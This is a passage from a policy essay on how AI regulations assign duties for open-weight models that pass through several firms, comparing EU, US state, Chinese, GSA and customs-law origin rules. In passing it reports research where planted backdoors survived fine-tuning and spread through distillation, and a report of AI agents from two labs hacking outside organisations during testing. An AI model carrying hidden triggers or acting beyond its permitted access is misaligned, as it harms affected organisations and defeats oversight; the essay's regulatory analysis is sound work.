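The documentation is harder because the technical file must describe Lab A's training and testing process, which only Lab A knows. Firm C can publish a summary of the data it added itself, but it can't describe the data behind the other 71 percent of the compute. Its copyright policy can govern its own data collection, but Firm C can't check whether Lab A respected authors' opt-outs. Firm C can also protect its own servers, but guarding the weights has little point because anyone can download them.

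The Commission softens this for companies that become providers by modifying a model. They have to document only their modification and the data they used for it, though a company that modifies a systemic-risk model takes on the full safety duties. The guidelines contain no equivalent limit for a company that becomes the provider through the exclusion rule. A company that only builds an app on Lab A's model could therefore have to document more than one that retrained the model extensively.

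Firm C might not know that it is a provider. The exclusion rule depends on what Lab A wrote in its licence, and Firm B may have dropped that licence along with the name. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine only providers that broke the rules intentionally or negligently, so an honest mistake might be a defence. But a company that sells an app built on a model of unknown origin, without asking who trained it, would have trouble showing that it took care.

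In practice the rule would probably make careful companies avoid undocumented models. Firm C could ask Lab A for the missing records, choose a model whose developer accepts the EU's duties, or take the risk. Avoidance is a reasonable result for a government that wants to protect its own market, and the government would not have to determine which country Lab A is in. But the rule puts the whole burden on Firm C, although Lab A knows more about the model, and Lab A can escape that burden with a single sentence in its licence.

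### American states bind the developer

Three American states base the coverage of their frontier AI laws on who trained the model. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two.

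These laws cover frontier models, which are trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, as engrossed by the state senate, defines a frontier developer as a person who trains or starts to train such a model. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Illinois will also require them to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028, which neither of the other states does, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

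Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets these laws as covering any developer whose models people in the three states can access, wherever the developer is based, as in Europe. Unlike in Europe, the duties stay with the company that trained the model when somebody else sells it.

The chain in the worked example uses 5.64×10^25 FLOP in total, a little over half the threshold, so the laws cover none of the three companies. To see what the laws would miss in a bigger chain, suppose that every company used three times as much compute.

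| Firm | EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it | State laws, original chain | State laws, with triple the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | No duties, because its licence excludes the EU | Missed (4×10^25) | Over the threshold (1.2×10^26), but spared the heaviest duties if its revenue is below $500 million |
| Firm B | Probably no duties | Missed (4×10^23) | Missed (1.2×10^24) |
| Firm C | Provider of the model | Missed (1.6×10^25) | Missed (4.8×10^25) |

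The finished model in the tripled chain took about 1.7×10^26 FLOP to train, but Firm C did not do all of that training itself, so it does not appear to be a frontier developer. Only Lab A is over the threshold, and it is abroad and, as an open-weight lab, may earn too little to meet the revenue test.

High thresholds do spare small companies. Crowell & Moring reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, although analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But the thresholds count only the computing power used in training. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that a developer can also get more ability from a model by giving it more computing power while it works on a problem, for instance by having it attempt the problem many times.

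### China regulates the public service

China's main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023. They place duties on any company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through another company's interface. They do not cover companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. When a service from abroad breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked.

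The rules for services built on someone else's model are the ones that bear on laundering. A company that calls a model already on the national filing list, instead of training its own, can complete a simpler registration with its provincial internet regulator. The national regulator counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024, and provincial offices registered 105 applications through the simpler process that year. Providers must also display the name and filing number of the model they use. A technical document from February 2024 told companies that build on a third party's foundation model to use only a filed one.

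If China were the covered market, Firm C could not have relied on Firm B's renaming, because it would have needed a filing number and a renamed copy of an unfiled model has none. Nobody has to trace the weights back to Lab A, because Firm C must either point to a model on the list or go through the full filing itself. But the system depends on the regulator reviewing models before the public can use them, which is much heavier control than the EU exercises over models. The assessments cover political content as well as safety, but other governments could copy the filing list without copying what China tests for.

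### The case for ignoring origin

A supply rule treats a model the same way whoever made it. A European startup and a Chinese lab that each place a model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP on the Union market have the same duties, so neither can complain of discrimination. Governments therefore avoid many of the trade disputes that an origin rule could cause. A developer also cannot escape these duties by moving abroad if it still sells in the covered market, so the rule does not penalise companies for staying.

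The regulator also has a simpler job. It can start with an app on sale, identify the company selling it and ask for test results. Sellers cannot change the result of a safety test by swapping contracts, the way California's electricity importers could change their recorded emissions.

However, the Commission's version still sometimes requires tracing a model's ancestry. Whether a duty applies does not depend on origin, but deciding who bears it can require finding out what Lab A's licence allowed and how much compute Lab A used. A simpler rule that always made the last commercial supplier responsible would be easy to apply, but it would give thousands of app makers duties that the original developer could have met once.

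A more basic problem is that some safety duties concern how a company behaves while it trains a model. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the Illinois bill, lists among them internal governance, cybersecurity and the management of risks from a developer's own use of its models. Firm C can test whether the finished model helps people build weapons, but it cannot learn from such tests whether Lab A's staff could report a danger without losing their jobs. A supply rule may therefore be enough for duties about properties that the seller can measure, but duties about the developer's conduct need an origin test, because a regulator has to know who the developer was.

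### Where a supply rule runs out

Internal use is the hardest case for a rule based on supply, because a company can train a powerful model and use it for its own research without supplying it to anyone. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. An assistant that answers a travel company's guests would qualify, for example. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act's preamble exempts other purely internal uses of a company's own model, but not of models with systemic risk. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds four ways to read Article 2 as covering internal deployment, along with several objections. The most complicated objection concerns the exemption for scientific research.

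That exemption is already in dispute. Constantin (2026), in ‘AI must remain under human direction’, cites an October Euronews report that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked into outside organisations. Lawyers argue that the Act does not cover testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not apply to tests in real-world conditions, so the dispute may depend on whether a test becomes a real-world test when an agent gets out. Illinois's approach is clearer on this point because a developer's duties don't depend on supplying the model to anyone.

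An open release can count as placing a model on the market, so a lab cannot escape the EU's duties just by charging nothing. The AI Act may even reach too far. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish models or code alongside their papers on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face could be liable. But free downloads leave another gap. If Lab A excludes the EU and a student in Lyon downloads the weights anyway, nobody seems to be the provider, because Lab A opted out, no company has integrated the model into a product for sale, and the Act does not regulate people who use AI systems for purely personal purposes. Across many thousands of downloads, this is a large amount of unregulated use, and only measures aimed at the sites that host the files could reduce it.

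Small sellers are hard to police because there are so many of them. The EU's duties for model providers have no minimum revenue, so they could fall on a five-person company that builds an app on an excluded model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies to any company with turnover below €500 million. A company that takes in €20 million a year could be fined up to three-quarters of its annual revenue. The Commission would probably fine such a company far less, and it probably won't find most of them. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the unit responsible for the new powers had 36 people.

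According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission gained those powers on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties for model providers took effect. Models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models, require fixes and impose fines. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though the Commission describes technical discussions with providers as its preferred first step. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, 2026. This summer the EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which could apply to Firm C's app as well as its model, until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, according to Mayer Brown's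 *EU AI Act News* (2026).

These measures are most useful against companies with something to lose in Europe. A provider with no office, customers or assets there can ignore the duty to appoint a representative, leaving the AI Office with nobody in the Union to question. It can also ignore a fine, unless a court in its own country will enforce it. A recall order would have little effect on open weights, since the provider cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded.

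## Choosing what counts as a model's origin

A regulator enforcing duties about a developer's conduct has to know whose model it is, and that question can have several correct answers. The American chip company Nvidia made AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a small reasoning model, by further training a model from DeepSeek. DeepSeek had made its model by further training one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Nvidia's model is American if origin means the publisher's country and Chinese if it means the source of the weights. The drafter has to choose one fact that determines origin under the rule, and the right choice depends on the risk.

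### Six kinds of fact

Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don’t have passports*, separate six kinds of information about where a model comes from. They work for Cisco, the network equipment company, and VAIL, which identifies models by their behaviour. Both companies make tools for tracing ancestry, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but the categories are useful whoever does the tracing:

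- Organizational attribution: which companies developed, released, licensed or distributed the model.
- Model-weight provenance: the chain of earlier models from which its weights descend.
- Data provenance: where the training data came from and what happened to it on the way.
- Model-mediated training influence: which other models wrote training text for it, labelled its data or scored its answers during training.
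- Operational control: who hosts the running system, updates it or keeps technical authority over it.
- Behavioral characteristics: how the model acts in tests, which can be evidence of ancestry without being ancestry.

Chang and colleagues count formal distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher, as part of the weight chain even though it copies no weights. They classify ordinary training on another model's text as influence. A drafter who borrowed these categories would have to decide whether to keep that distinction.

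The list leaves out where the training computers were located, a criterion drafters often choose because customs law relies so heavily on place. Location would matter to a regime that inspected data centres. For most other purposes, a buyer learns very little from it, since a lab can rent computers abroad and their location leaves no trace in the weights.

### Which fact fits which risk

One common worry is that a foreign government will use its legal power over a developer, for example by ordering it to hand over customers' data. The developer's home country identifies that government, but a company can change its home country. Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Drafters therefore often add a test of ownership or control, based on who can appoint the directors or decide important matters.

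Neither test establishes whether the developer has any user data to hand over. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers sends Alibaba no data, and Alibaba can't update or switch off that copy. Chang and colleagues therefore tie legal compulsion, remote access and service interruption to facts including hosting, update authority, ownership and telemetry (the usage data that software sends back to its maker). They note that a rule based on the publisher's country can be too broad for a model running locally. Such a rule can also be too narrow if it goes by the seller's nationality, because it would let a domestic brand sell access to a model that a foreign company hosts and updates every week.

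A government could also press a developer to hide something in a model before releasing it. Hosting the model elsewhere does not protect against this, because the behaviour is in the weights. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers planted backdoors, hidden triggers for bad behaviour, that survived later fine-tuning and safety training. In one experiment, a backdoor passed from a teacher model to its student through distillation. Because the researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, the experiments show that this can happen but not how often it does. The relevant facts for this risk are the model's weights, data and teacher models. This ancestry mainly helps an evaluator decide where to look, and only tests of the finished model can establish whether it inherited anything harmful.

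A rule based on ancestry would also cover many models. According to Nvidia's own documentation, 27 of the 46 Nemotron models in VAIL's catalogue descend from Alibaba's Qwen weights, and Chang and colleagues found, by comparing model fingerprints, that the resemblance to Qwen remains after Nvidia's retraining. Nvidia has also used Qwen models to generate training data, so even a Nemotron model that it trained from scratch may have been influenced by Alibaba's models. If a rule counted data and teacher models as well as weights, few models would have a single origin.

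Chang and colleagues then list the policy purposes that such facts can serve: remote access, inherited behaviour, dependence on a supplier who might cut off access, and sanctions or buying preferences, where nationality itself can be the criterion. Missing safety tests are not on the list, and none of the six kinds of fact would reveal them. A buyer could know everything about a model's weights, data, teachers and hosting and still not know whether anyone had been required to check it for dangerous abilities.

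### A government that wanted to buy American

The US General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that federal agencies buy through, so its terms affect a large part of the American software industry. In March 2026 it published a draft clause for AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The clause would have required contractors to use only "American AI Systems", defined as "AI systems developed and produced in the United States", and banned "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".

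These provisions refer to several different facts about a model. "Produced in the United States" seems to refer to where the model is made, so an American lab might fail that test by renting a Norwegian data centre for one training run. "Developed" by a foreign entity refers to who made the model, and "controlled" could mean owning the company or operating the system. GSA did not define a component either, so the ban might have extended to a Canadian researcher's open-source library.

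Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* pointed out that the draft did not settle when a system counts as "developed and produced" in the United States. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that industry critics also objected to the ban on foreign components because it could cover open-source data and research. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) treats "American AI Systems" as an undefined term. The draft does define it, but the nine-word definition leaves so much open that this description is nearly right.

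In June GSA replaced the ban with a preference. Contractors would have to "maximize" their use of models that met a set of criteria, summarised in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). A company incorporated in the United States and subject to US law had to develop, manage and operate the model. No foreign government could have the power to compel disclosure of government data. Nobody under the direction, influence or control of a foreign adversary, a Commerce Department category that includes China and Russia, could develop or operate the core model. Models could include incidental foreign components, such as open-source code and published research, if these brought in no security risk or foreign control.

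GSA had also clarified its concern by asking the public whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign owners whose changes to a model "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions". The new criteria fit this concern about tampering and remote access much better than "produced in the United States" did.

They still leave the status of Nvidia's model in doubt. Nvidia is an American company and can run the model itself, so the main question is whether the underlying Qwen weights are part of the "core model" or an incidental open-source component. If they are core, someone has to decide whether Alibaba is under the Chinese government's "influence". "Maximize" also has no number attached, so a contractor choosing between an American model and a cheaper Chinese one could not easily tell how much extra cost it had to accept.

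The summer's comments were mostly about what contractors could find out and which other companies they could hold to the terms. According to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), most contractors only integrate or use models that other companies own, and commercial developers typically don't share the facts GSA wanted certified. PSC (2026), a contractors' trade group, welcomed the move towards screening foreign ownership by risk but said that passing the terms down to the developers of open-weight models was unworkable. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) also wanted a risk-based standard to replace absolute language about foreign components.

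*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected that the clause could shut out open-source AI. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That is a good argument if the risk is data theft, but Nvidia, which has 27 Qwen-based models in one catalogue, also has its own reasons to prefer this approach.

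GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. It took effect on October 19, 2026, and GSA planned to add it to its main schedule of contracts on November 6. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause now covers AI that the government buys. It generally leaves out tools that contractors use only internally, so a consultant could probably still use Qwen to draft a report for an agency.

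The final clause keeps requirements on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But contractors do not have to pass them down for open-source components or for "fully open" models, whose developers have published the architecture, weights, code and datasets. Open-weight models such as Qwen and Kimi do not get this exception.

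It is unclear how much the missing exception matters. GSA now defines a subcontractor as a firm that supplies something in connection with the contract and handles government data. If a contractor downloads Qwen and runs it on its own servers, Alibaba handles none of that data, so it is probably not a subcontractor and the contractor would have nobody to pass the terms to. The contractor alone would have to answer for the model's origin.

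The origin criteria don't cover whether a developer tested its model for dangerous abilities, so a two-person startup in Ohio could satisfy all of them with a model that nobody had evaluated. GSA handles safety separately. It reserves the right to run its own automated assessments and requires contractors to report weakened safeguards within seven days.

### An origin rule for the code in cars

The US Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on connected vehicles includes an origin rule for software, which is much easier to apply. It addresses the danger that someone in China or Russia could collect drivers' data or interfere with cars remotely. It covers only the software that connects a car to outside networks and the software that drives it without a human. The ban on this software starts with model year 2027.

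The department based the test on the supplier. A carmaker may not use covered software from anyone whom China or Russia owns, controls or directs, or who is subject to their jurisdiction. The ban applies to people and firms acting on either government's orders, and to companies that are incorporated or headquartered in either country or have their main place of business there. It also applies to a company anywhere else that such people can control, whether through a majority of shares, a dominant minority stake, seats on the board or a contract. A supplier that moved its headquarters to Singapore would therefore still be barred if it remained under such control. An American company's code is not barred merely because a Chinese citizen on its staff wrote some of it.

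Carmakers may keep software that Chinese or Russian suppliers wrote before March 17, 2026, as long as no such supplier maintains or alters it afterwards. For example, a carmaker could keep a Chinese company's old Bluetooth software by having an unconnected firm take over its upkeep. Whether old code is allowed therefore depends on who can still change it, not on who wrote it. The department also exempted open-source software, unless a company has modified it for proprietary use without sharing the changes.

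GSA has a good reason to treat open weights differently from open-source software, because hidden behaviour is harder to find in weights. A programmer can read source code line by line and look for functions that shouldn't be there, but nobody can yet read 2.8 trillion weights that way. Publishing the training data as well only partly solves the problem, because few buyers could afford to repeat the training and check. A drafter who followed the car rule closely might still exempt most open-weight models, because the developer of a downloaded model, like the developer of old code, has finished with it and cannot alter the buyer's copy.

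The car rule is also easier to apply because a carmaker has contracts with its suppliers and can question them before it certifies its compliance to the department. Airbnb and DoorDash had no contract with the Chinese developers whose models they used, so the same test would be harder for them to apply.

### Whether the producer was under the regime's duties

Both American rules guard against foreign control, while a safety regime is meant to prevent the sale of a model whose maker had no obligation to test it. The most useful fact for a safety regime is therefore whether the producer had to follow the regime's rules when it trained the model.

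This often differs from nationality. Suppose the EU is the covered market. The AI Act binds a Korean lab that sells its own model in Paris, even though the lab is foreign. A German lab that trains a model only for customers in Asia has no duties under the Act for that model, because the lab never places it on the Union market. If a reseller in Singapore then renames the German model and sells it to a company in Madrid, a nationality rule would admit it as European, even though it has escaped the Act as completely as Lab A's model did.

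Coverage, unlike nationality, also depends on when a model was trained. A model that a French company trained in 2024 is French, but the EU's duties for model providers began only in August 2025. The company can still test the finished weights, but it cannot go back and give its staff a protected way to report dangers during training. A rule would need a cut-off date like the one for car software, and a decision on whether later testing is enough for older models.

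A domestic startup may be exempt from the duties because its model is small, and it would be odd to treat that model as coming from outside the regime. A drafter could write that a model has covered origin if the regime's duties bound every firm that trained its weights, at the time of that training, ignoring any firm whose training was too small to trigger them. Lab A's 4×10^25 FLOP exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the exception doesn't apply and its model lacks covered origin. The same training falls below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so Lab A has not bypassed California's rules, because it would have had no duties even if it had trained the model in Sacramento.

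Under the same wording, the test ignores Firm B because it added so little compute, even though Firm B weakened the safeguards. If Lab A had been a covered producer, the finished model would have passed the origin test. Only tests on the model that Firm C sells would detect the damage, so this kind of origin test has to be combined with duties on the seller.

Being covered also doesn't show that a developer fulfilled its duties, since a covered developer may skip its tests and a non-covered one may test carefully by choice. Coverage is useful because a regulator can demand a covered developer's records and fine it for lying about them. Regulators would already have some of the information, since the European Commission could check whether Lab A had ever notified it. But they would first have to learn that Firm C's model descends from Lab A's, so this definition also needs weight ancestry.

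A coverage rule also lets a lab change its status. Lab A could accept the regime's duties for its next model, and companies like Firm C could then use that model without trouble. Under a nationality rule, Lab A gains nothing by testing its models, because it would still be foreign. It is uncertain how many labs would accept the duties, particularly among those that earn nothing in the covered market. Buyers with other priorities may even hold such compliance against a lab. GSA's March draft, for example, would have required contractors to disclose whether anyone had modified a system to comply with a foreign government's rules.

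### The worked chain under each definition

The table below applies each candidate to the model as it leaves each firm, assuming that every firm trains in its own country and Firm C hosts its own app.

| Fact the rule names | Lab A's model | Firm B's renamed version | The model in Firm C's app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest developer's home country | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Ownership or control of that developer | Outside | Outside | Inside, unless a foreign company controls Firm C |
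| Place of training | Outside | Outside | 72 percent outside, 28 percent inside, by compute |
| Weight ancestry | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Data and teacher models | Known only to Lab A | Firm B knows only what it added | Firm C knows only what it added |
| Who hosts and updates it | Whoever downloads it | Whoever downloads it | Inside |
| Producer under the regime's duties | No | No | Only for Firm C's own training |

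Home country, ownership and hosting all make Firm C's app a domestic product. A rule based on any of them would encourage the chain it was meant to stop, since a domestic company could make Lab A's model domestic by putting its name on it. Weight ancestry has the opposite problem, because Firm C could add a hundred times as much compute as Lab A used and the model would still descend from Lab A's. The coverage test gives a split result, because Firm C used 28 percent of the training compute while under the duties and Lab A used 71 percent while not under them. To produce a yes or no, the rule needs a threshold at which Firm C's work makes the model its own.

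## Substantial transformation in trade law

Customs officials have had to decide for more than a century when further work turns an imported product into a new one. In 1908 the US Supreme Court ruled that the brewer Anheuser-Busch had not manufactured anything by cleaning and coating imported corks for its beer bottles, because the treated corks were still corks. Manufacturing had to produce something new and different, with "a distinctive name, character, or use".

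American courts still use these words to define a substantial transformation. A product that passes through several countries takes the origin of the last one where it was substantially transformed. This test looks like a ready-made way to decide whether Firm C has changed Lab A's model enough for it to count as Firm C's own, and there are decades of rulings on it, some about software.

### Three ways to measure a transformation

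World Trade Organization (WTO) members agreed in the *Agreement on Rules of Origin* to write one shared set of rules based on substantial transformation within three years, but they never finished. A draft from late 2008, the *Harmonized Rules of Origin*, still had brackets around product rules that the responsible committee had not adopted. MercoJuris, republishing WTO figures from May 2026, reports that 58 members apply rules of origin outside their preferential trade deals, 61 apply none and 21 have not said. An AI regulator therefore has no agreed international definition to borrow.

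According to the NUS Centre for International Law's *Rules of Origin* (2016), governments agree on the basic concept of substantial transformation but measure it in three ways.

One test for substantial transformation is a change of tariff heading. Customs schedules put every kind of good under a heading, and a product gets a new origin if processing moves it to a different one. Cotton cloth and cotton shirts have different headings, so shirts sewn in Vietnam from Indian cloth are Vietnamese. The test is easy to apply because importers already have to declare the heading. But it can't distinguish a base model from a fine-tuned version of it, because no schedule gives them different headings.

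Some governments measure the share of value added instead:

value added = (cost of the finished product − value of imported inputs) ÷ cost of the finished product

In *Energizer Battery, Inc. v. United States* (2016), the U.S. Court of International Trade considered a military flashlight that workers in Vermont assembled from almost entirely Chinese parts. The flashlight cost $23.55 to make, of which $12.96 went to imported parts and $10.59, or 45 percent, was added in Vermont. It would count as American under a rule that required 35 percent of the cost to be added domestically, but as Chinese under one that required 50 percent.

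This calculation is badly wrong for open-weight models. Firm C paid nothing for the renamed model, so its imported inputs count as zero and its app counts as 100 percent domestic by value, even though Lab A did 71 percent of the training.

The third method is to name the process that confers origin, such as cutting and sewing for clothes. The WTO agreement requires governments that use this method to specify the process precisely. A rule for models could name the first long training run, which would keep the origin with Lab A whatever Firm C did afterwards. It could equally name the last round of training, which would give the origin to Firm C, and customs law doesn't help a drafter choose between the two.

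### Operations too minor to count

Customs codes often list operations that never confer origin by themselves. The EU's list includes sorting, washing, repacking, attaching labels and the simple assembly of parts into a complete product. Without such a list, a trader could send finished shirts through a third country, sew in new labels and claim a new origin.

Even a list leaves room for argument over what "simple" means. US regulations for the North American Free Trade Agreement defined simple assembly as fitting together five or fewer parts. Energizer pointed out that its flashlight had about 50 parts. The court replied that the definition might be deliberately generous to the agreement's members, and that 19 of the parts were screws, washers or nuts.

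A list of minor operations for models could start with renaming, hosting, converting the file format and quantizing, so Firm B's new name would not change the model's origin. But customs officials wrote their lists to exclude work that takes little effort, and a little effort can make a model much more dangerous. A customs officer would reasonably call removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model for $4,400 a minor operation, but it is one of the first things a safety regulator would want to know about.

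EU customs law also disregards processing whose purpose was to avoid a trade measure. In 2018 Harley-Davidson told investors that it would move production for Europe out of the United States because of retaliatory EU tariffs. It then made motorcycles for Europe in Thailand and claimed Thai origin for them. The European Commission rejected the claim, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld that decision in 2024. Harley-Davidson had published its motive, which few companies do. The rule would also not cover companies like Airbnb that choose a foreign model for commercial reasons.

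### Chips, programs and flashlights

Most of the recent American rulings on software origin come from government purchasing. Trade law limits many federal contracts to products from the United States and certain partner countries, so sellers ask U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to decide where their products were last substantially transformed.

CBP relies on two judgments from 1982. In *Texas Instruments Inc. v. United States*, the importer wanted duty-free entry under a scheme for developing countries, which required 35 percent of a product's value to come from the exporting country, here Taiwan. Chips packaged there could count towards this only if the packaging had transformed them. Workers had cut the chips from silicon slices, mounted and wired them, and sealed them in protective cases. The appeals court held that this work was more than assembly and had produced a new article.

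*Data General Corp. v. United States* applied the substantial transformation test to programming. The company imported blank memory chips, and its engineers changed connections inside them to store a pattern. The government called this a brief, one-step finishing operation. The court disagreed, counting the time and expertise that went into designing the pattern as well as the step of copying it onto a chip. It found that programming established the essence of the chip and treated the programmed chips as American.

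Training a model resembles programming a blank chip, because the weights are random numbers before training and afterwards hold everything the model has learned. The judgment therefore supports treating a model as originating where its developer trained it. It helps much less with Firm C, which started with a model that already worked. People can also retrain a model as often as they like, whereas an engineer could, in practice, program Data General's chips only once.

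CBP also distinguishes writing software from loading it onto a device. Inside Government Contracts' *Downloading an Operating System Does Not Substantially Transform Laptops* (2015) covers a ruling that installing an operating system on foreign laptops did not change their origin. Davis Wright Tremaine (2016) describes a transceiver, which sends and receives signals, that was useless when it arrived from China. CBP found that loading German software onto it in the United States did not change its Chinese origin.

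Software sometimes changes the origin of hardware. FreightWaves' *CBP determines country of origin for Ethernet devices* reports that network switches became American once they had American software, because they couldn't work as network devices without it. CBP reached a similar result in July 2026 for an ultrasound machine that could produce images only after its assembly and programming in the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Rules on Origin of Ultrasound System*. But Crowell & Moring's *Software Application Insufficient to Substantially Transform Existing Hardware Components* (2017) explains that CBP found no transformation when an application was added to scanners and printers that already worked, because it gave them a specific use without changing their basic function.

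The Energizer case shows how courts treat work on parts that already have a purpose. The flashlight's parts kept their names and shapes, and nearly all had been designed for that particular flashlight. Trained workers assembled them in about seven minutes. The court ruled that the flashlight was Chinese and gave little weight to the 45 percent of costs that Energizer had incurred in Vermont. An earlier judgment had rejected value added as a factor altogether, because the goods of two importers who did identical work but charged different prices could have different origins.

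The court distinguished the flashlight from a case in which cutting and sewing Chinese cloth into pillowcases in Hong Kong did count as a transformation. Firm C's lawyer would compare Lab A's model to the cloth, because Lab A released it for others to adapt and did not know that anyone would turn it into Firm C's app.

An opposing lawyer could reply that the model already held conversations and wrote code before Firm C modified it, much as the scanners already scanned. In another case, an American company converted a Brazilian military cargo plane to fight fires. According to Crowell & Moring's *It's a Plane* (2017), CBP decided that the plane remained Brazilian because the conversion had not changed its "fundamental identity". This seems to me the closer comparison for light fine-tuning, but 40 percent more training is harder to classify.

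Courts settle such questions case by case. CBP took more than five months to rule on one of the software products below and more than six on the other. In that time, many AI developers would have released a new model.

### Where software is compiled

CBP is most consistent about purely software products, and its approach there is the least suitable for safety. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into object code, which computers can run. CBP holds that this step, the software build, is a substantial transformation. In an earlier ruling described by the law firm Steptoe, CBP treated source code as a set of components and the compiled program as the product.

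U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruled in *Country of Origin of Unifyia Platform Software* (2025) that a security product was last substantially transformed in the United States, although a team in India wrote 80 percent of its source code. Engineers in the United States designed the product, corrected the code and started an automatic process that compiled it.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning FLY Server* (2025) reached the same conclusion about a tool for moving files between Microsoft systems. Programmers in China worked four-fifths of the hours spent writing its source code. Staff in the United States did most of the other work, including the build, which took 15 percent of all development hours. CBP based its decision on the build and cited an earlier case in which an American build was enough even though programmers had written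 the source code in Malaysia.

Compiling a program preserves what it does. If a programmer abroad hid a backdoor in the source code and nobody noticed, the American product would contain it too. The US rule on connected cars avoids this problem because it depends on who supplied the software and who can still change it, not on where it was compiled.

The nearest equivalent for a model is converting its weights into a format that a particular phone or server can run, which takes very little computing. The comparison isn't exact, because Lab A's weights, unlike source code, can already run on a computer. But if a regulator accepted the comparison, Firm C could make Lab A's model count as domestic in an afternoon, without training it further.

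### Russian diamonds and Russian oil

An import ban that determines origin by a product's last transformation can let in goods made from the banned country's raw materials. The United States banned Russian diamonds in March 2022, but under its rules a Russian stone became Indian once it was cut in India, which cuts and polishes about nine in ten of the world's diamonds. Traders could therefore keep selling Russian stones in New York without lying about their origin.

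The G7 countries and the EU closed this gap for larger diamonds by basing their bans on where a stone was mined. From March 2024 they banned Russian stones of one carat or more even if they had been cut in another country, and that September they lowered the minimum to half a carat. The American order explicitly covers diamonds that have undergone a substantial transformation outside Russia. The bans still do not cover smaller Russian stones cut in other countries.

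The effect on Russia is hard to isolate. Alrosa, the state-controlled company that mines most Russian diamonds, reported much lower profits for 2024. But laboratory-grown stones were pushing down prices at the same time, and Alrosa's rival De Beers was also cutting production.

The EU banned seaborne Russian crude in December 2022 and Russian refined fuels two months later. Refineries in India and Türkiye bought Russian crude and sold diesel and jet fuel to Europe. Crude oil and refined fuel have different tariff headings, so refining changes the origin even under the simplest form of the substantial transformation test. When the EU's foreign policy chief criticised this trade in 2023, India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, referred him to the EU's own sanctions regulation.

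In July 2025 the EU adopted a ban, effective January 2026, on importing fuel that was refined in other countries from Russian crude. Importers have to show where the crude came from, unless the fuel comes from one of a few partner countries, such as Norway or the United States. The EU normally presumes that a country which exports more crude than it imports has refined its own. When a refinery mixes crude from many suppliers, the source of its fuel is hard to trace, as with electricity from California's shared grid. The Commission's guidance lets such a refinery qualify by keeping Russian crude in a separate production line, or by using none for 60 days before shipment.

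*Russian oil reached EU after ban, earning €500mn* (Euronews, 2026) reports an estimate that Russia has earned €500 million since January from fuel that reached the EU despite the ban, mainly through Indian and Turkish refineries. Measuring how much trade the ban stopped would also require an estimate of what Russia would have earned without it.

Britain introduced its own ban on May 20, 2026, but issued a temporary licence for diesel and jet fuel. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *UK to set end date for imports of Russian diesel* (2026) says the licence will end by January 1, 2027, and that the industry will get at least four months' notice of changes. A government that traces inputs may have to give buyers time to find other suppliers. DoorDash would need similar notice to replace its most deeply integrated model.

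Even when the tracing works, a refinery can send its non-Russian diesel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. This reshuffling undermines sanctions, which are meant to reduce Russia's income.

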